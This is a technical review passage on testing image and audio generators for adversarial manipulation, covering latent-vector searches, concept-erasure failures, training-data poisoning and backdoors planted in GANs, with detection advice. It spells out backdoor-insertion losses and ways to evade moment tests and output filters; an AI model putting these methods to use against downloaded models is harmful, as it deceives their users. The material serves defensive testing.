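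GAN-based restoration can also produce results that look convincing but are wrong. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) includes attacks on GFPGAN, which restores faces from poor pictures. The attacks make small changes to the low-resolution input that are intended to make the restored face look female or older. Many sharp faces match the same blurry input, but a deterministic network can output only one. If two nearly identical inputs lead to very different faces, a small perturbation is enough to switch between them. A network that returns a blurry average is less prone to such jumps, which is one reason to expect a trade-off between realistic detail and robustness.

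### Inserting a detail into a medical scan

A magnetic resonance scanner records spatial frequencies, which software converts into an image. Scanners skip many measurements to save time, so neural networks fill in the missing data. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make two such networks add features to the image that weren't in the patient. Neither network is a GAN, but the attack would work on any differentiable generator.

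They took a normal reconstruction $F(z)$ of the scanner data $z$ and drew a short white line in the middle to get a target image $y_t$. A mask $m$ is 1 where the line is and 0 elsewhere. The attack minimises

$$\frac{\|m\odot(F(z+\delta)-y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

within a fixed budget. The first term inserts the line, and the second keeps the rest of the scan as it was. Dividing by the size of each region prevents the large unchanged area from outweighing the small line. A tester could use the same loss to plant a false road marking in a translated street scene, for example.

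On brain and knee scans, 150-step attacks barely changed the input data. When the original and attacked data were converted to images without a neural network, their average structural similarity was about 1.00. The networks' reconstructions differed more, with averages between 0.68 and 0.98. The lowest average was for brain scans with a UNet, a common convolutional design. The intended change, a short line, covers little of the image, so a score of 0.68 suggests that the attack often changed much more than intended.

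Buğday and colleagues infer success from the final loss, which was almost always around $10^{-8}$ or lower. That isn't conclusive, because the scanner data use very small numbers (the perturbation budget was $10^{-6}$) and the loss is in squared units on a similar scale. Counting the scans in which a radiologist or a line detector finds the line would be more informative. The researchers also report that standard quality scores couldn't separate reliable reconstructions from altered ones, so a hospital couldn't rely on them to detect alterations.

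An attacker would need access to the raw scanner data, and someone with that access might find it easier to alter the finished image, so the experiment is most useful as a test of reliability. It doesn't establish Buğday and colleagues' further conclusion that ordinary noise can easily cause such false details, because a computed perturbation can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether neural networks are less stable than classical reconstruction methods. To assess the risk to patients, a tester would have to add realistic scanner noise to many scans and compare the reconstructions with fully measured ones.

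## Testing generators that start from a random vector

Many GAN generators take only a latent vector as input, which the program draws at random. Because there is no input image, an attacker who can choose the vector does not have to make invisible changes to one. *Out-Domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) showed that an attacker can choose vectors that make a generator produce pictures unlike anything in its training data. In one example, a generator of celebrity faces produced a handwritten digit.

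### Searching for the vector

The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, starts from a random vector $z$ and changes it step by step to minimise

$$L(z)=d\big(x_t,\,G(z)\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,\big(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i(z)\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images; the reported results use the mean squared error over all pixel values. The generator's weights stay fixed. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ and moves $z$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires white-box access to the generator but, unlike the attacks on autoencoders, no encoder.

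The second term is a penalty that makes the vector look like a random draw, in case the owner of the service checks vectors before decoding them. If each of the vector's $n$ entries comes from a standard normal distribution, the entries should average about 0, their squares about 1, their cubes about 0 and their fourth powers about 3. These expected averages are the moments $\mu_i$. The attacker's vector has its own averages,

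$$\tilde\mu_i(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j^{\,i}$$

and the weights $\omega_i$ set how much each mismatch counts. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for normal vectors and six for vectors with entries spread evenly between −1 and 1. Without the penalty, the search could settle on entries too large to pass as random draws.

### How close the outputs came

The experiments covered two kinds of generator, DCGAN and ACGAN. An ACGAN also takes a class label, such as "horse". The training sets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and ColorMNIST, which shows MNIST digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. The 128 target images came from four other collections: handwritten characters, faces, shoes and everyday objects. All images were 32×32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean squared error between target and output for normal latent vectors.

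| Training data | Latent size | DCGAN | DCGAN without the penalty | ACGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.0106 | 0.0089 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 0.0051 | 0.0039 | 0.0131 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 | 0.0091 |
| SVHN | 100 | 0.0186 | 0.0115 | 0.0267 |
| SVHN | 256 | 0.0114 | 0.0070 | 0.0169 |
| SVHN | 512 | 0.0095 | 0.0053 | 0.0163 |
| ColorMNIST | 100 | 0.0631 | 0.0405 | – |
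| ColorMNIST | 256 | 0.0529 | 0.0292 | – |
| ColorMNIST | 512 | 0.0437 | 0.0259 | – |

An error of 0.0037 means that a typical pixel value is off by about 15 of 255 brightness levels, so the target is still easy to recognise. Longer vectors gave closer matches because the attacker has to represent the target's 3,072 values with a few hundred numbers. The distribution of the latent vectors made little difference. With uniform vectors of size 512, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0036.

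The search failed on ColorMNIST. With the penalty, even the closest matches, which came from uniform vectors of size 512, had a typical pixel-value error of about 50 levels. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the failure to the training images' lack of variety, which they measured as the entropy of the pixel values. Error fell as entropy rose, but they compared only three datasets, which also differ in other ways.

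In the threat model for the ACGAN, the defender sets the class label and the attacker controls only the vector. The search still found a match for every target under every label, with errors 1.4 to 2.6 times those for the DCGAN.

The paper sets no error threshold for success, and a low error can be easy to get. For example, almost any pale picture will have a low error against a target with a few black strokes on white. A tester who repeats the experiment therefore needs a point of comparison, such as the closest match among several thousand ordinary outputs.

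GANs with a ResNet generator resisted the search even when trained on CIFAR-10. Pasquini and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible, but they give no figures. A search can also fail because the gradients are poor, even though a suitable vector exists. Before relying on such a generator, a tester should try many more starting points and a different optimiser.

### What the statistical tests miss

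The researchers imitated a careful defender by applying the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the distribution of a vector's entries with the expected one and gives extra weight to extreme values. All the normal vectors and at least 99% of the uniform ones passed in every setting. The paper concludes that an attacker can make these vectors "statistically indistinguishable" from genuine ones. That claim is too strong, because a vector can pass this test and still differ from a random draw in ways the test doesn't measure.

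The test ignores the order of the entries. Sorting a randomly drawn vector's entries from smallest to largest leaves its moments and Anderson–Darling score unchanged, although a random draw would almost never come out sorted. The paper supports its penalty with the theorem that a distribution's moment generating function identifies it, but the penalty uses only four or six moments. As applied here, the theorem also concerns only the distribution of single entries, not how the entries depend on each other.

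The forged vectors also pass too often. The researchers set the test to reject 5% of genuine vectors. Nine DCGAN generators with normal vectors and 128 targets each give 1,152 forged vectors. About 58 of that many genuine vectors would fail, but none of the forged ones did. This is probably because the penalty pulls each moment towards its theoretical value, while the moments of genuine vectors scatter around it. For a genuine vector with 100 entries, the average fourth power of the entries typically differs from the theoretical value of 3 by about 1.

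A defender could count how many of a user's vectors fail the test and become suspicious if none do. An attacker who expected this could copy the moments of a real random draw instead of the theoretical moments. A check on the vector alone is therefore open to an adaptive attack, and a tester should write such an attack before trusting the check.

### When the attack matters

A random draw has a negligible chance of producing one of these pictures. Suppose a picture stays recognisable only while each of 100 entries stays within 0.5 of the attacker's value. A draw from a standard normal distribution falls into any such interval at most 38.3% of the time, so the chance for all 100 is at most $0.383^{100}$, less than 1 in $10^{41}$. An ordinary user of the face generator will almost certainly never see the digit, so the danger exists only if an attacker can supply or influence the vector.

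Pasquini and colleagues describe a website that generates pictures from its visitors' input and lets them save and share the results. An attacker submits a forged vector, and the site displays an offensive picture as its own output. They note that such sites often run the generator in the visitor's browser or use a public model, either of which gives the attacker the weights.

If the browser sends the finished picture to the server, an attacker can replace the picture directly and doesn't need to manipulate the vector. Manipulating the vector gives the attacker a new capability only where the site rebuilds the picture from a submitted vector, or where a shared link contains the vector and another visitor's browser decodes it. A tester should look for these two designs in particular.

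A user who can enter only a seed, a whole number from which the program computes the random vector, has much less control. 32-bit seeds can produce only about 4.3 billion vectors, far too few to be likely to include an arbitrary target. The attacker also can't follow a gradient through the random number generator.

### Changing a vector in transit

In the kitten example from the tests of autoencoders, the attacker could not alter the latent vector on its way to the receiver. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, consider an attacker who can. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the vector and looks for

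$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_{\text{dec}}(z+\delta),\,f_{\text{dec}}(z)\big)$$

or, in a targeted attack, minimises the distance between the output and a chosen image. Lu and Chen ran ten PGD steps against VAEs for MNIST, small pictures of clothing and CelebA faces. The decoded images got steadily worse as the budget grew. With an all-black target on MNIST, the output was almost completely black at $\varepsilon=1.0$.

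That budget is large. If it limits each entry separately, as the paper's PGD formula suggests, every entry can move by a full standard deviation of the distribution that VAE training aims for. An all-black target is also easy to reach, because most pixels in an MNIST picture are already black. The experiment shows that an attacker can erase a digit, but Lu and Chen publish no results for other targets, so it remains unclear how well the attack can replace one digit with another.

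They also conclude that deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders output a single vector instead of a distribution, resist these attacks better than VAEs. On their area measure, where higher is better, one deterministic model scored 0.0490 on MNIST and the matching VAE scored 0.0431, but on CelebA the scores were almost equal, at 0.0376 and 0.0375. The MNIST difference isn't convincing either, because two tables differ by more than that for what appear to be the same two VAEs under the same attack. One table gives scores of 0.069 and 0.129, and the other gives 0.0431 and 0.0432.

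Adversarial training of the decoder at a budget of 0.05 helped against changes of about that size, but against much larger changes the trained decoder scored worse than the original on structural similarity. Tests should therefore include budgets well above the one used in training. If the system attaches a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute, the receiver can reject an altered vector no matter how fragile the decoder is.

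### Starting noise in diffusion models

A diffusion model starts generation from random noise, which serves the same role as the latent vector. Developers often choose this noise deliberately. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (Mannering, Huang and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) adjusts it to make images clearer and closer to the text prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses pink noise, which is stronger at coarse scales than at fine ones, to get more varied images. A service that rejected all unusual starting noise would also block these harmless uses.

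The argument that forbidden outputs are too rare to matter does not apply to diffusion models that have learned the forbidden content. Some developers try to erase a concept, such as nudity, by retraining parts of a finished model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts that ask for nudity. One image per prompt was generated with a fixed seed, and then 20 more with other random seeds.

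For the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, nudity reappeared in 4% to 25% of the new images with four of the erasure methods, although nobody had altered the prompt or searched for special noise. The method with the highest rate in the study, 55%, had hardly worked even with the fixed seed, when 76% of its images failed. The method with the lowest rate, 1%, clearly reduced image quality.

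One seed per prompt was enough to estimate the overall failure rate. For the method ESD, 14.0% of the fixed-seed images failed, compared with 12.75% of the images from 20 seeds. But a single seed is misleading for deciding which prompts are safe. Users can also retry. If every image has a 4% chance of failing, at least one of 20 attempts will fail 56% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because failures cluster on certain prompts.

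Komaei Koma and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the erasure method picks its training noise. Their program draws 20 starting points, scores the resulting images with a classifier, and trains on the four starting points whose images show the most forbidden content. This cut the reappearance rate by 50% to 87.5% for the four methods. The researchers acknowledge that rare seeds may still bring the content back.

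An attacker who has the model's weights can use inversion to work backwards from an image to starting noise that reproduces it, instead of drawing noise at random. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) uses this method to recover concepts that developers had tried to erase. The paper describes the recovered noise as about as likely as an ordinary draw. But the likelihood of Gaussian noise depends only on the vector's length, so this is a weaker check than matching four moments, as Pasquini and colleagues did.

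### A flaw or an expressive generator

It is debatable whether a generator that produces an out-domain example has failed, since a random vector has no correct picture. A vector of 512 numbers is one sixth as long as the target's list of pixel values, so it isn't surprising that a flexible decoder can use it to approximate an unfamiliar picture. The better results with longer vectors fit this explanation.

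Pasquini and colleagues moved gradually from a vector that produced a face to one that produced a digit, using the same face generator. Along the way, the black of the hair and the reflection on the forehead stretched until they formed the digit. The generator built the digit from parts it had learned for faces, not from a hidden store of digits.

The ACGAN results are harder to excuse because developers train an ACGAN to produce the kind of object that the label names, and the defender sets that label. If the label is "horse" and the output is a shoe, the generator has failed at the task it was trained for. A model that generates an erased concept is also harder to excuse, because its developer has claimed that the concept is gone.

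When inversion recovers a picture of an erased concept, a control can help show whether the model still remembers the concept or can reproduce any picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* took a picture of a church, a concept the model was supposed to have forgotten, and shuffled its patches. Inversion recovered the shuffled picture less accurately than the intact one, and from less likely noise. A model that could reproduce any picture equally well should have shown no difference. However, shuffling also creates hard edges between patches, which may be difficult for any model of natural images to reproduce. An intact photograph of something the training data never contained would be a fairer control.

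### Running the test

The tester should begin by finding out who controls the vector, because this determines which outputs an attacker can reach.

| What the user controls | What an attacker can reach | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector or starting noise | Any output that a gradient search can find | Targeted search, with and without the moment penalty |
| A vector on its way to a decoder | Outputs for nearby vectors | PGD on the vector at several budgets, with random changes of the same size as a control |
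| A seed | Outputs for the available seeds, by trial and error | Many seeds for every prompt or label |
| Only a "generate again" button | Whatever the model produces by chance | The share of forbidden outputs in a large random sample |

If the service doesn't need vectors from its users, the server can draw them itself, which removes the first row. Sliders that adjust a face's age or smile may still give users partial control. The search should then cover only the vectors the sliders can produce.

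The search should target the pictures that would do the owner the most harm. Where possessing such pictures is illegal, the tester can use a harmless picture that is equally unlike the training data. The tester should run the search from several starting points, show the results to people, and report the pixel error alongside that of the closest ordinary output.

A tester needs about 300 randomly sampled images with no failures to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For a text-to-image model, the tester needs that many for each prompt. Even a large random sample is unlikely to reveal a trigger that a malicious publisher has planted in the latent space.

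Checking the vector is no substitute for checking the picture. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who inspects outputs would be stronger than the one they tested against. An output filter detects an offensive picture however random its vector looks, and it also catches failures that occur by chance.

But the filter is usually a classifier, and an attacker can search for a vector that makes the generator produce a forbidden output that also passes the filter. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) used a similar method on a diffusion model, adjusting the starting noise until the output fooled a ResNet-50 classifier, with only slight changes to the pictures. In 2024, Hu and Pang warned that attackers could also use pictures from an ordinary, well-trained GAN to fool classifiers and evade detection. The tester should therefore add the filter's score to the loss and repeat the search,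 counting only outputs that pass the filter and that a person still recognises as forbidden.

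## Checking training data and ready-made generators

The tests so far manipulate the inputs to a finished model. An attacker can also change the model itself by planting examples in its training data or altering its weights before someone downloads it.

### Damaging a GAN through its training data

*Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (Rudavskyy and Miri, 2022) tested whether malicious training images can lower the quality of a GAN's output. The attacks targeted the discriminator because the generator learns from its feedback. If the discriminator rates bad images too high or good ones too low, that feedback misleads the generator.

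An attacker can make two kinds of malicious image. For an "early epoch decoy", the attacker trains a GAN for only one or two passes through the data, then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter its crude output until a discriminator rates it as real. For a "downgrade decoy", the attacker uses PGD to alter a genuine training image until the discriminator rates it as fake. The attacker knows the victim model's architecture and training settings but not its weights, so perturbations computed on the attacker's own discriminator have to work on the victim's as well.

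The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), with decoys making up 10% or 20% of the data. Two of the four GANs, CGAN and ACGAN, take a class label. WGAN uses a smoother measure of the distance between real and generated images, and WGAN-GP adds a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Rudavskyy and Miri ran every combination 50 times. They counted an attack as successful only if the middle half of its FID scores did not overlap with those from two controls: a GAN trained on clean data, and a GAN trained on crude images without PGD. The second control matters because any bad training data can harm a model.

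| GAN | Successful attacks on MNIST | Successful attacks on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| ACGAN | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| WGAN | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Rudavskyy and Miri conclude that these attacks are hard to carry out in practice, since 19 of 32 failed and only WGAN-GP was vulnerable across datasets. (ACGAN was also vulnerable on both datasets, but in only one setting.) But they add that the risk may be higher than this count suggests for real systems, which are more likely to use advanced designs and complex data. WGAN-GP was the most advanced of the four designs and Fashion-MNIST the harder dataset, and only this combination remained vulnerable after they filtered the data.

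There is little evidence for that qualification. Without the filter, the attack succeeded more often on MNIST, the simpler dataset. The decoys for CGAN and ACGAN came from only one of the ten classes, which may have made those two GANs look more resistant than they are. Both datasets consist of 28×28 greyscale images, so we can infer little about photographs from the results.

The filter was Defense-GAN, which here detected malicious images using a GAN trained on clean data. Rudavskyy and Miri accepted losing 20% to 30% of the good images to false alarms. They projected that with 20% decoys, WGAN-GP's median FID on Fashion-MNIST after filtering would be 130 for early epoch decoys and 124 for downgrade decoys, compared with 119 for crude images without PGD. The perturbations therefore raised the projected FID by only 9% and 4% over the crude images. Retraining every GAN on filtered data would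 have taken too much computation, so they assumed that FID falls linearly as the number of decoys falls. A defender with enough clean data to train the filter's GAN might do better to leave out the untrusted data altogether.

The decoys were not subtle, since the PGD budget was 1.0 for pixel values between −1 and 1, which is half the full range if it applies to each value separately. Rudavskyy and Miri argue that a person might mistake early-epoch decoys for an ordinary fault, but they didn't test this with people. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, who can delete bad images found in a training set without knowing whether a fault or an attack put them there.

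A tester can adapt this experiment by training the same GAN several times on trusted data and several times with the new data added. Comparing the two sets of runs shows whether the new data cause more damage than the normal variation between runs.

### Why a backdoor needs more than poisoned images

Because a classifier's training data include both images and labels, an attacker who can add examples can train the model to connect a trigger in an image with a chosen label. An ordinary GAN's training data contain only images, and the training program draws the latent vectors itself, so an attacker can add a target picture but cannot tie it to a particular vector.

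Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, work out what should happen. If an attacker adds $p$ copies or variants of the target to $n$ clean images, a well-trained generator will produce the target in a share

$$\frac{p}{p+n}$$

of its random outputs. In their experiments, the poisoned share had to be at least 10% before the generator produced a reasonable likeness of the target, and at that level the training became unstable. The attack also gives itself away. If one output in ten shows the target, a tester who looks at 50 random outputs has a 99.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

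The same share of poisoned data therefore affects the two kinds of model differently. To poison a classifier, an attacker needs enough examples to teach it the link between trigger and label, whereas poisoning an unconditional GAN takes enough to change what the generator produces in general. The classifier's planted behaviour stays hidden until someone presents the trigger. An attacker can also plant a trigger in a generator if the training data include the generator's input. A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, and many image-to-image translators learn from pairs of images, so an attacker can put the trigger in the caption or input image and the target in the output.

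### A claim of invisible poisoning

Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, claim to have planted a backdoor in a GAN that takes an image as input, using perturbations too small to notice. They add a third network, PoisonerNet, which perturbs the training image by at most 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 10 of 255 brightness levels. The GAN has a 30% chance of receiving the perturbed image at each training step. They report that the generator acquired a hidden response, that a standard detector missed the poison, and that the poisoned system often produced better-looking pictures than the clean one.

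The evidence supports none of these claims well. Faisal and Jhuma describe experiments with two public datasets, several poisoning rates and three repetitions, but their results come from training on a single picture. To test for the backdoor, they put a small square in the corner of the input and measured how much the output changed in that corner. The change was 0.0236, about 3 brightness levels if the output uses the same scale. An unpoisoned generator that keeps part of its input would also show some change there, and they report no test on a clean generator. PoisonerNet's perturbations also cover the whole image, so it is unclear how the generator could have learned to respond to a square.

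The detector flagged the 10% of training images whose internal features lay farthest out along the direction of greatest variation. Its precision was 0.300 and its recall 0.105. This was no better than chance, since 30% of the images were poisoned and picking 10% at random would give a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.10. But we would expect the same result if the poison had no effect on the features.

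Faisal and Jhuma produced the better-looking pictures by passing the GAN's output through Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the model follow an outline. They extracted the outlines with one edge detector for the clean system and a different one for the poisoned system. The change of edge detector alone could explain why the pictures differ, so it undermines their claim that the poison carries over into Stable Diffusion. To confirm a suspected backdoor, a tester should run the same trigger through a clean model with every other setting unchanged.

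### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

An attacker who controls training can directly train a model to produce a chosen output when a trigger appears. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, did this with autoencoders and GANs. For the autoencoders, the trigger was a small coloured square on the input image. On some batches, they added the square and trained the model to output either a fixed picture or the input with its colours inverted, instead of the input itself. On CelebA, the backdoored autoencoder rebuilt ordinary faces with a mean squared error of 0.0031, only about 0.0004 more than a clean model, so a test of ordinary reconstruction quality would not have revealed the backdoor. It produced the inverted faces with an error of 0.0036.

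For the GANs, the trigger was a single entry of the latent vector, set to −100. The generator learned from two discriminators at once by maximising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(z))\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{\text{bd}}(G(z_{\text{bd}}))\big]$$

Here $D$ compares normal outputs with the ordinary training images, and $D_{\text{bd}}$ compares the outputs for triggered vectors $z_{\text{bd}}$ with the attacker's target images. The FID for normal outputs was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

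This trigger is easy to block with a limit on the size of each entry, because a draw from a standard normal distribution will never reach −100 in practice. However, Salem and colleagues note that other triggers would work too.

Their targets are harder to deal with because each picture is normal and only the mix is wrong. The triggered MNIST generator produced only the digits 0 to 4, and the triggered CelebA generator produced only women's faces. If a company used such a generator to create training data for another model, the attacker could skew the data without producing any image that an output filter would stop.

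### Two aims in one loss

Salem and colleagues' method needs the training data and a full GAN training run. Rawat and colleagues showed that an attacker needs neither if they start from a generator that someone else has trained. They expect many companies to download ready-made generators because training one is expensive. StyleGAN, which generates high-resolution faces, reportedly took more than 41 days to train on one Tesla V100 graphics processor.

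The attacker has two aims. The altered generator $G^*$ must produce the planted output when it receives the trigger, and it must behave normally on ordinary random vectors. Rawat and colleagues combine the two in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

With one trigger and one target picture, the second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}=\|G^*(z_{\text{trigger}})-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

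An attacker who starts from a clean generator $G$ can use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G^*(z)-G(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

which penalises any difference between the old and new outputs on ordinary vectors. The clean generator supplies as many examples of normal behaviour as the attacker wants, so the attacker needs no training data. The balance between the two aims needs little tuning, since any $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 gave an effective backdoor in the experiments.

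The researchers compared three ways of using this loss:

- Training from scratch (TrAIL) uses the ordinary GAN loss for the stealth term, so it requires the training data.
- Retraining (ReD) starts from a clean generator and adjusts its existing weights.
- Expansion (ReX) leaves the original weights alone and adds new units to some layers, training only those.

They also describe a much cruder attack, in which the attacker puts two generators in one file, with a switch that selects the second when the trigger arrives. On all other inputs, its outputs match the clean generator's, so testing through a web interface will not find the attack. But anyone who can open the file can see a second computation path and a branch that ordinary generators don't have.

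### Why a backdoor leaks and random sampling misses it

Without such a switch, a neural generator is normally continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the latent vector causes only a small change in the picture. Suppose the target differs from every normal image by at least a distance $\Delta$, and the trigger is a vector that the normal distribution could produce. As the vector moves away from the trigger, the output can't jump from the target to a normal image, so a region around the trigger always produces abnormal images. Rawat and colleagues prove that normal sampling has a probability greater than zero of landing in this region.

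The size of the region depends on how steeply the output changes. If the output changes by at most $K$ times as much as the vector, every vector within $\Delta/K$ of the trigger gives an output closer to the target than any normal image is. The attacker wants $K$ to be large near the trigger so that the region is small. In the experiments, outputs did change quickly from the target to ordinary digits or faces. The attacker can also place the trigger far from the origin, where normal draws rarely fall, although this may leave unusually large weights or biases in the first layers.

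A probability greater than zero can still be too small to matter to someone who tests by sampling. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a trigger whose entries are all positive, in a latent space with 128 dimensions. Suppose the backdoor leaks so badly that every vector with only positive entries produces an abnormal picture. Such a region is called an orthant, and it is what a quadrant becomes in more than two dimensions. Each entry of a random vector is positive with probability ½, so the chance of landing in the orthant is

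$$2^{-128}\approx 3\times 10^{-39}$$

A tester who had drawn a billion vectors a second since the universe began would have had about one chance in a trillion of seeing an abnormal picture.

An orthant is also probably far larger than a real leak. Most of the experiments use vectors with 100 entries, and by my calculation, a ball of radius 1 around a typical vector of that size has a probability of roughly $10^{-101}$.

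### What each inspection finds

Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on DCGAN generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a VAE for MNIST. The target was a coloured drawing of a devil's face, which none of these models would normally produce. To test random sampling, they drew a million outputs from each generator and recorded the one closest to the target. They also ran a gradient search for the latent vector whose output came closest, the same method used to find out-domain examples in a generator without a planted trigger. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The squared errors appear to be sums over all pixel values.

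| Generator | Error of the planted output | FID of normal outputs | Closest of a million random outputs | Closest output found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 51.4 | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| Two discriminators (BAAAN) | 1.023 | 54.3 | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| Trained from scratch | 2.261 | 53.6 | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| Retrained | 0.0029 | 51.5 | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| Expanded | 0.0030 | 51.6 | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

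Neither FID nor random sampling reveals the backdoors in the retrained and expanded generators. Their FID scores are almost the same as the clean generator's. The search recovered the target almost perfectly from the retrained generator but failed on the expanded one.

The clean generator is an important control because a search can push many clean generators towards strange pictures, so finding an odd output doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The evidence against the retrained generator is that the search reached an error of 0.0024 on it, compared with 263.19 on a clean model. The expanded generator's error of 362.50 doesn't mean that it is less able than a clean one to produce the devil's face, because the researchers repeated the experiment with several triggers and reported the worst result for the defender. The search may have come closer with some of them.

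Rawat and colleagues suspect that the search failed because the gradients through the added units vanish. They got better results by looking for vectors that strongly activate the added weights, but a tester first has to know which weights those are. The structure of the file can supply this information. In an expanded middle layer, the weight matrix has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0\\ 0 & W^*\end{pmatrix}$$

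where $W$ holds the original weights and $W^*$ the new ones. The old and new units don't interact, so if the attacker doubles the layer's size, half of the matrix consists of zeros. The researchers could detect the attack this way on the small image datasets. A tester could therefore look for blocks of zeros first and then aim the search at the suspicious units. An attacker who expected this might reorder the units or replace the zeros with tiny values, so the check should not rely on the zeros being exact or in one place.

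A more basic limitation is that the defender had to know the attacker's target already, because the search measured the distance to the devil's face. Without knowing the target, a defender can search for outputs that differ as much as possible from normal ones, but Rawat and colleagues give no success rates for this. Such a search also wouldn't help with targets like those of Salem and colleagues, where the planted pictures look normal.

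The next table follows the researchers' summary of which inspections work. "With expertise" means the inspection needs considerable skill or information about the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Structure and weights | Random sampling | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second generator behind a switch | A trained generator | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Target images added to the training data | Training data and method | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
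| Two discriminators (BAAAN) | Training data and method | Misses it | Misses it | With expertise |
| Training from scratch | Training data and method | Misses it | Misses it | With expertise |
| Retraining | A trained generator | Misses it | Misses it | With expertise |
| Expansion | A trained generator | With expertise | Misses it | Misses it |

The MNIST VAE is an exception to the last row, because the search recovered the target from the expanded model with an error of 0.0238. The VAE's decoder has about a tenth as many weights as the DCGAN generators, and Rawat and colleagues think smaller models give the search a smoother surface to follow.

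The retraining and expansion attacks worked when the trigger was a random vector, a vector of zeros or a vector whose entries were all 100. A tester can try the zero vector and a few extreme ones in seconds, but the trigger may be a random vector that doesn't stand out.

A backdoor can also produce more than one picture. In another experiment, any vector whose first 50 entries were zero made the digit generator produce a range of clothing pictures. Retraining gave more convincing clothes than expansion did, but disturbed the normal digits more.

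### StyleGAN and WaveGAN

The StyleGAN experiment shows that an attack on a large model can take little work. StyleGAN turns the latent vector into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, and a simple layer copies this 18 times, once for each input of the network that generates the face. If these 18 vectors can vary independently, the network can produce many things other than faces. Rawat and colleagues first found 18 vectors that gave a recognisable stop sign. They then replaced the copying layer with a trained one that outputs those vectors for the trigger and nearly identical copies of the intermediate vector for any other input.

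The attack took less than a day on one V100, a small fraction of StyleGAN's training time. On 10,000 ordinary random vectors, output pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. The new layer added 4.7 million weights to a model of 26.2 million, an increase of about 18%, which Rawat and colleagues consider too small to raise immediate alarm. The new layer's weights also looked normal, so they believe that searching for the target is the only way to find the backdoor.

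I think this is too pessimistic for such a well-known model. The original copying layer has no trainable weights, so a tester who compares the file with StyleGAN's published design will find 4.7 million weights where there should be none. The tester could also search for a latent vector that makes the 18 copies differ strongly, which requires no knowledge of the stop sign. The paper doesn't report either test. They would be less useful for an unfamiliar generator with no published design.

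The other large experiment used WaveGAN, which generates one-second audio clips. The researchers took a model trained on Bach piano music and altered it to produce a drum sound in response to ten different triggers. A filter at the end of the network gave poor gradients, so they first worked out what signal would have to enter the filter for the drum sound to come out. Retraining and expansion reproduced the drum sound about equally well, with errors of 0.43 and 0.42. But the retrained model's normal output differed from the original's by 3,028.9 on average, compared with 1.4 for the expanded model. Retraining may therefore be much easier to notice than expansion in audio, at least for someone who has the original model.

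### Before using a downloaded generator

Rawat and colleagues recommend combining inspections because no single one detects every attack. The tester needs the model file, because the switch attack can't be detected through a web interface. Besides extra paths and blocks of zeros, warning signs include large bias values, more weights than similar models need, units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and layers that block or randomise gradients. Sampling many outputs is still worthwhile because it catches crude poisoning. Testers who run the gradient search should also check that its gradients haven't vanished.

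An attacker who knows which random seed the victim will use can predict the vectors the program will draw and make one of them the trigger. The backdoor then activates without any further access. A malicious publisher can encourage the victim to use a known seed by supplying example code that sets one, as the ordinary example code for StyleGAN does. The user should therefore choose a new seed and keep it secret. An unusual latent distribution is another warning sign, because gaps in it could hide the abnormal pictures around a trigger.

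The user can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. One way is to continue training the generator to reproduce its own normal outputs. The trigger almost never comes up in this training, so the generator may gradually lose the planted response. Another way is to remove units that contribute little on ordinary inputs. In a small test on MNIST generators, Rawat and colleagues disabled half of the units in one layer, and normal outputs changed little. The planted picture broke up in the generators from their own three attacks, and in the expanded generator the trigger produced a normal digit again. The planted picture survived in the generator made with BAAAN. They call the test preliminary, and they didn't try the method against an attacker who expected it.

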